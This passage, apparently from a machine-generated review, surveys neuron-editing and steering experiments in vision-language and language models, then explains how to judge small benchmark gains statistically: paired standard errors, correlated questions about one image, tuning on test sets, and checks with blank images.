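Every edit had a small effect, so the experiment tested mostly weak edits, which is another reason for caution. If the output measure is the probability of a correct answer, the interval also includes an advantage of almost one percentage point for the selected neurons, which is more than the 0.2 points that Wang, Zhao and colleagues gained in VQA by amplifying object neurons. The result is therefore evidence against a large advantage, but not against one of the size reported for images.

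Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got a starker result with quiz questions in *Detection Without Correction*. They took a direction that separates correct from false answers and added it to the hidden state at six strengths in seven text-only models. This corrected none of the false answers. They edited one layer at one position, and say they can't tell whether the direction has no causal role or the edit was badly set up.

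Both groups counted an edit as successful only if the answer became correct. This standard is demanding because a neuron that is active when an answer is probably wrong may contain no information about the right answer.

### Personality traits in a classifier and in the answer

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) measured how an edit affects both a classifier and the model's own answer. They used 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. They asked Llama 3 8B to name each statement's trait in one word. For each trait, they looked for neurons that were more active on its statements than on the others.

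They set activations to fixed values instead of multiplying them. For example, to move a statement from agreeableness to extraversion, they set the extraversion neurons near the top of their usual range and the agreeableness neurons near the bottom.

They first edited 30% of the neurons in layer 16, about 4,300, and checked how a linear classifier trained on that layer labelled the result. For some traits, the classifier switched to the target trait more than 80% of the time and rarely switched to any other. Raising the target trait's neurons was enough to avoid most switches to unintended traits. Lowering only the true trait's neurons spread the statements across the other four traits, and the target received only about a fifth of the switches, roughly what chance would give.

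The edits changed the model's own answers much less. Editing 30% of the neurons in the whole model, close to 138,000, switched up to about half of the answers to the intended trait. Extraversion was the easiest to produce. For agreeableness and negative emotionality, unintended switches were about as common as intended ones, and many were to extraversion. Edits for conscientiousness and open-mindedness had only weak effects. Editing layer 16 alone almost never produced the intended trait in the answer, even though it can redirect a classifier in most cases.

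Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model counteract the edit. The edit's success with the classifier is also partly a result of how they chose the neurons. They selected neurons that separate the five traits, using the same 60 statements on which they trained the classifier. When thousands of these neurons are set to values typical of extraversion, any classifier trained on that layer will classify its activations as extraversion. A shift in a classifier's output is therefore poor evidence that an edit will change behaviour.

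The answers are better evidence, but the study didn't test randomly chosen neurons as a control, and setting any 138,000 neurons to extreme values could change many answers. The study also measured only a one-word label, so it doesn't show whether longer text would change too.

### Super Neurons: reading activations without editing them

Neurons that only predict the answer can still be useful. In *Taking Shortcuts for Categorical VQA Using Super Neurons*, Musacchio, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used single activations in vision-language models to answer yes-or-no questions without changing the models. These activations appear to be entries of the hidden state after each layer rather than feed-forward neurons. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 131,072 such entries (32 layers × 4,096).

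The method treats each unit as a classifier, counting an activation above zero as "yes" and any other activation as "no". The team scored every unit on up to 3,000 training questions and kept the most accurate, which they call Super Neurons. They combined these units by averaging or by majority vote to answer new questions. The table gives the accuracy on new questions.

| Questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average | Vote | Qwen3-VL-4B | Average | Vote |
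|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 89.8 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| InstaOrder (which object is in front?) | 65.0 | 66.1 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| InstaOrder (does one object hide another?) | 64.9 | 64.5 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| VizWiz (photos by blind people) | 65.6 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 80.1 |
| CLEVR (synthetic shapes) | 51.3 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 83.7 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
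| A-OKVQA (general knowledge) | 54.8 | 61.4 | 72.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 53.5 | 57.4 | 48.4 | 81.1 | 82.9 | 82.4 |

The gains on POPE are modest but appear in both models. The largest gain, 17.2 points for LLaVA on A-OKVQA, is misleading. The team turned each four-option question into four yes-or-no questions, so always answering "no" would score 75%, more than the vote's 72.0%. The vote accepted 52% of the correct options and 21% of the wrong ones, while LLaVA itself accepted 94% and 58%. The vote's $d'$, which measures how well it told right options from wrong ones separately from its tendency to say "yes", was 0.8, lower than LLaVA's 1.3.

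The opposite happened with Qwen3-VL on hidden objects. The model scored 85.2% by answering "no" almost every time, but it detected 3% of the cases in which one object hides another. The averaged units scored lower overall but detected 40% of those cases.

With so many units to choose from, some will score well by chance. If the predictions of all 131,072 units were random, the best unit would still get about 54% of 3,000 questions right. The best unit for LLaVA on CLEVR got 54.4%, and the units selected for CLEVR were no better than LLaVA itself on new questions.

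#### Stopping after the first layer

The method can save time because the model doesn't have to finish its answer. On POPE, the team stopped after the language model's first layer and got an accuracy of 89.8% and an F1 of 90.2, both the same as the full model's.

The timings suggest a possible explanation. The shortened version takes as long as the full model to process the prompt, 0.085 seconds, and saves time only afterwards, so it may be reading its units at the first word of the model's answer. A unit in the first layer could then register whether that word is "yes" or "no", as in the bottom row of the table of diagrams. The units in later layers must contain more information than that, since they are more accurate than the model. The reported speed-up also falls from 5.1 times to 1.9 if the full model is limited to one token.

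#### Side effects that reading avoids

The method does not change any activations, so the model's captions, text transcriptions and conversations stay the same. A fixed scale factor could alter these outputs because it is equivalent to changing the weights. If the units do badly on some kind of question, one can use the model's own answer for those questions instead.

Reading answers from the units can still replace a right answer with a wrong one on the questions it is used for. On ScienceQA, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 53.5% to 48.4%. Someone also has to choose which questions to answer this way and provide labelled examples of each kind. The team found that the method needs more than about 100 examples to beat the model. It has so far answered only questions with a fixed set of answers, and Musacchio and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work.

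### Better selection and edits to several layers

Most of the failed edits changed a single layer, at neurons or along directions chosen for detection. Choosing better units or editing more layers might make it possible to control the answer. HONES supports this in VQA, since neurons chosen for their effect on the answer outperformed random ones.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain why the choice matters so much. They gave each sparse autoencoder feature in two text-only models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the words that activate the feature match the words it promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the words it promotes. Few features scored high on both. One feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero.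 Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another feature, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, produced fluent sentences about hair. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. Selecting neurons by activation alone, as researchers did for image domains, objects and cultures, does not test whether they affect the output.

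*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a model's answer to a question changes with its image tokens, and uses the result as a steering direction. The paper reports that this direction steers better than those from trained classifiers, with 256 times fewer training images.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer and the prompt. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten vision-language models which quarter of a picture an object is in. They pushed the hidden state at the object's name from the average for one quarter towards the average for another. In the earliest layers this hardly changed any answers, although the states there already differ between quarters. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the effect mostly peaked between layers 8 and 16. It almost disappeared in eight of the ten models after the prompt "Let's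 think step by step". An edit that fails at one layer with one prompt may therefore work at another layer or with another prompt. In Janus-Pro, however, one edit moved the model's immediate choice to the target on 40% more of the questions than a random push did, but the accuracy of its written answers didn't change.

The best evidence for the reply comes from text-only experiments on models that can call tools such as a search engine. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) could detect unnecessary calls from as few as two neurons, but editing the neurons their classifier relied on worked no better than the controls. They then chose neurons by how much each one contributed and added a separate direction in each layer. In Qwen3-4B, this reduced calls to tools that didn't exist from 53% to 11%, compared with 58% when they used random neurons from the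 same layers.

As a side effect, this control reduced correct calls in Qwen3-1.7B from 87% to 60% of the cases that needed a tool. The group reduced the problem by using the classifier to decide when to edit. Averaged over six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Neurons that predict a mistake can thus help decide when to edit, even if they are the wrong ones to change.

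The reply works less well for the content of an answer. Ke and colleagues could make a model call a tool or hold back, but the share of calls with wrong details, such as a wrong date, did not change in either direction. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, steering made it abstain 18 to 44 percentage points more often. Where it kept giving the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering rarely produced the correct answer, even when the unedited model sometimes gave it. In these experiments, edits could switch a model between two responses, such as answering and abstaining, much more easily than they could correct a fact. A VQA experiment that records only accuracy would not detect this kind of control, because "I don't know" scores the same as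 a wrong answer.

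## What a small benchmark gain shows

Wang, Zhao and colleagues raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on COCO-QA from 64.51% to 64.74% by amplifying object and question-word neurons. On another set of similar questions, the gain might have been twice as large, or accuracy might have fallen slightly. How likely these outcomes are depends on how many answers the edit changed, which the paper does not report.

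### Corrected and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers the same $N$ questions before and after an edit, and each answer is either right or wrong. The edit corrects $b$ wrong answers and spoils $c$ right ones, so the gain in accuracy is $(b-c)/N$. The standard error of the gain measures how much it would typically vary from one set of questions to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates it from the difference in score on each question. Here the difference is 1 for a corrected answer, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 for all others, which gives

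$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} \;\approx\; \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N} .$$

If an edit has no real effect on accuracy, measured accuracy will still rise or fall by at least two standard errors about one time in 20.

Ren and colleagues list 38,948 test questions for COCO-QA, so a gain of 0.23 points on the full set is a net increase of about 90 correct answers. The table shows three ways to reach that increase.

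| Answers that change between right and wrong | Corrected | Spoiled | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 629 | 539 | 0.09 points | 2.6 |
| 5% | 1,019 | 929 | 0.11 points | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1,992 | 1,902 | 0.16 points | 1.4 |

Chance alone would produce a change this large about 1% of the time in the top row and about 15% of the time in the bottom row. The published averages are the same in all three rows, so they aren't enough to tell whether the gain is real.

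A share between 3% and 10% seems plausible, based on other experiments. When Zhao and colleagues switched off a random 1% of neurons, between 4.7% and 7.0% of the answers changed, though this includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which $b+c$ leaves out. Wang, Zhao and colleagues edited fewer neurons and did not switch them off, but they chose neurons that matter more.

The smaller results are even less certain. Janus-Pro's gain of 0.11 points on COCO-QA is at most 1.3 standard errors if 3% or more of the answers changed. The apparent harm to counting is also uncertain. LLaVA-NeXT lost a net 15 of 2,755 answers to "how many" questions, which is 1.6 standard errors if 3% of those answers changed and 0.9 if 10% did.

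Testing the model on the same questions before and after the edit makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 38,948 questions, the standard error of their difference would be 0.34 points, and a gain of 0.23 could easily be due to chance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared many pairs of language models on shared questions. For most pairs, the variance of the difference was about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one model. At 64.5% accuracy, that means one model is right and the other wrong on about 23% of questions. An edited model and its original should differ in this way on fewer questions, so smaller gains are detectable.

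#### A minimum from results by question type

Even without $b$ and $c$, scores by question type give a minimum for the number of answers that changed. In LLaVA-1.6, *NeuronEye* gained a net 120 answers on relation and distance questions and lost a net 85 on counting and depth. At least 205 answers therefore changed, so the overall gain of 35 is at most 2.4 standard errors. If 15% of the 2,638 answers changed, the gain is only 1.8 standard errors. The gain of 82 answers in Qwen2.5-VL is much less likely to be due to chance, since it is 3.6 standard errors even if a fifth of all answers changed.

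The ±0.3 points that the paper reports beside Qwen2.5-VL's overall score is the standard deviation over three training runs. All three runs used the same test questions, so the margin leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Sida Wang illustrates this with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each model gives the same answers every time, repeated runs show no variation, but the second model is still not reliably better.

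HONES has the strongest evidence that its gain is not due to chance. The gain that Wang, Hu and Jiang found in LLaVA-1.5 is about five standard errors on the full test set. The learned factors also beat simple doubling of the same neurons by 1.25 points, which is about 3.2 standard errors by the same calculation.

#### How many questions a test needs

A team can also turn the formula around before running a test. Let $f$ be the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and $g$ the true gain as a fraction. To get a result of at least two standard errors in four tests out of five, the team needs about

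$$N \approx \frac{7.8\,f}{g^2}$$

questions. If 5% of answers change, a gain of one point takes about 3,900 questions, but a gain of 0.2 points takes about 98,000. COCO-QA is too small to detect such a gain reliably unless the edit changes very few answers.

For a single culture in CVQA, with 100 questions and nine answers that change between right and wrong, the standard error is three points. A test of this size can reliably detect only a loss of more than about eight points, and the average loss in Qwen2.5-VL was 5.5.

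### Several questions about one photograph

The calculation treats every question as independent. This is reasonable for COCO-QA, which has one question per image according to the survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), but VQA v2 averages between five and six. Wang, Zhao and colleagues amplified the neurons for the objects in the image, so an edit that helps with one question about an image may well help with the others.

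If each photograph has $m$ questions and the changes in score have a correlation of $\rho$ within a photograph, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho .$$

With $m = 5.4$ and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.44 and the standard error is 1.2 times as large. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.8 times as large, so a gain of three standard errors would shrink to 1.7.

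Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on maths problems for language models. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Questions about one photograph are probably much less alike than variants of one template. Qiu also tested tasks from the same software repository, and their typical correlation was only about 0.03.

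In VQA v2, the correlation can also be negative. An edit that favours one answer tends to correct one question of a matched pair and spoil the other, so these changes partly cancel and the average varies less. Miller's formula for grouped questions covers both cases. It adds up the differences within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}} \Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2} ,$$

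where $d_i$ is the change in score on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average change. It also works with VQA v2's partial marks. For VQA v2, a group should contain both photographs of a pair and all their questions. Free software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can do this kind of calculation.

### Choosing settings on the test questions

Comparing a gain with its standard error is valid only if the team chose the edit before seeing the test results. Suppose the team instead tries five values for each of the two amplification coefficients and reports the best of the 25 combinations. Suppose also that no combination has any real effect and that the standard error is 0.11 points, as in the middle row of the COCO-QA table. The best of 25 independent results would then average about 0.22 points, almost exactly the reported gain.

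Neighbouring coefficients give similar answers, so the actual inflation would be smaller. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues do not say how they chose theirs, and a gain of 0.23 points is small enough for this to matter. One remedy is to require a larger gain after more attempts. After 25 attempts, a gain has to reach about 3.1 standard errors to be as convincing as a gain of two standard errors after a single attempt.

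Choosing the settings on separate questions is better, but some questions may appear in both sets. Ren and colleagues found that 23% of COCO-QA's test questions also occur in its training set, and that 19% occur there with the same answer. A team that learns scale factors on the training questions could therefore reward the model for repeating answers from the training set. Reporting the gain separately for test questions that don't occur in the training set would show whether it depends on this repetition.

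### Higher scores without better sight

A gain can be far larger than chance would produce and still have little to do with the image. For example, exact matching favors shorter or more conventional answers, so an edit can raise the score by changing only the wording. To check for this, one could compare the length of the answers before and after the edit and count the corrections that only replace one acceptable word with another.

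A small gain could also come from a model giving common answers more often. In COCO-QA as a whole, 3,116 answers are "two", equal to 36% of the number of counting questions. An edit that makes a model say "two" more often could raise its counting score without making it count any better. CV-Bench, the main test in *NeuronEye*, has similar patterns. According to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that mention one. A model could do well on these questions by learning that books are usually in front. *NeuronEye* did not improve depth scores in either model, so this shortcut can't explain its gains, but the distance questions could have their own patterns.

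Models can answer some questions in vision benchmarks without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) tested language models on only the text of these benchmarks. The models correctly answered 66.7% of the questions on AI2D, which covers diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. An edit could raise scores on such benchmarks by changing how the model uses the question or its general knowledge.

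The most direct way to check whether a gain comes from better vision is to repeat the test with blank images. Suppose an edit raises accuracy from 60% to 63% with the real photographs and from 40% to 43% with grey rectangles. The model has probably become better at guessing the answers people usually give to such questions, and there is little reason to think its vision has improved.

Random sampling can also produce a gain, as it may have for CNS. Miller gives an example in which each question has two possible answers, and the model's probability of choosing the right one is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. A model that samples its answers scores 67% on average, while one that always gives the more likely answer scores 75%. An edit that only makes the model more confident could close part of this gap.

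### A test plan for rescaling

A team that wants to show that scaling certain neurons improves answers about colour could divide the photographs into three groups. It could use the first to find the neurons, the second to choose the scaling factors and all other settings, and the third for a single final test. HONES uses this kind of split. It also has only one question per photograph, which avoids the problem of grouped questions.

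The final test should include several sets of random neurons from the same layers, scaled to change the residual stream about as much as the selected neurons do. If the team tunes the scaling factors for the selected neurons, it should tune those for the random neurons just as thoroughly, so that both benefit equally from picking the best setting.

The team also needs to measure the noise floor, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test for this, which compares two samples from the same model. The report on the edit should then give the number of answers that changed from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and from one wrong answer to another, overall and for each question type. With ten question types, one or two may show a sizeable change by chance, so the results for individual types need a stricter threshold.

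#### Testing for side effects

For side effects, a "not significant" result from a small test is weak evidence that there are none. If 5% of the answers in a 500-question test switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about one point, and most such tests would miss a true loss of 1.5 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, with the acceptable range fixed in advance. For example, a team might accept a change of less than one point on yes-or-no questions about objects. It would then have to show that the whole confidence interval lies within one point of zero. With 3,000 questions and the same share of switched answers, a 90% interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the measured change, so that change would have to be smaller than about 0.3 points.

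The visual tests should cover tasks that the edit was not meant to improve, such as captioning, reading text and counting. Questions about objects should cover both objects that are in the image and objects that are not. A fixed scale factor also needs text-only tests, such as general knowledge and questions with a false premise, because it stays active when there is no image. An edit confined to image tokens does not need text-only tests, because a text-only prompt has no image tokens.

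Open-ended answers are harder to score. Researchers often have another language model rate them, and the ratings depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors ignoring these choices were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Using several raters and prompts, with some human ratings as a check, would give a more realistic margin of error.

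Including an edit with known side effects also helps to check that the tests can detect them. Ablating the most frequently active neurons in Qwen2.5-VL would be a good choice, because it changed 17% of the answers in CVQA while accuracy rose by about one point. If the tests show nothing unusual after that edit, they are probably too weak to rule out side effects from a milder one.

#### What the main experiments included

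The table compares four experiments with this plan. For HONES, it covers the factors learned for VQA.

| Test | Wang, Zhao and colleagues | HONES | *NeuronEye* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tuning | not stated | yes | for weights, not for layer or number of clusters | neurons found on separate questions |
| Random units | for ablation only | yes | random clusters, in one model | one set per model |
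| Matched edit strength | no | no | roughly | no |
| Flip rate | no | no | no | yes |
| Error from the choice of questions | no | yes, in one model | no | no |
| Results by question type | yes | no | yes | by culture |
| Other visual tasks | no | no | other kinds of question, including medical | no |
| Text-only tasks | no | no | not needed | no |
| Open-ended answers | no | no | no | no |

*NeuronEye* is rated "roughly" for matching edit strength between the real and random clusters. Layer normalisation gives the boost a similar length whichever clusters the method selects, but the learned strength could still differ.

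Researchers could fill some of the gaps in the table without running the model again. Any team that measured accuracy before and after an edit has already produced both sets of answers. If the team published them question by question, others could count how many answers the edit corrected and how many it made wrong, group the answers by photograph, and look for changes in wording.
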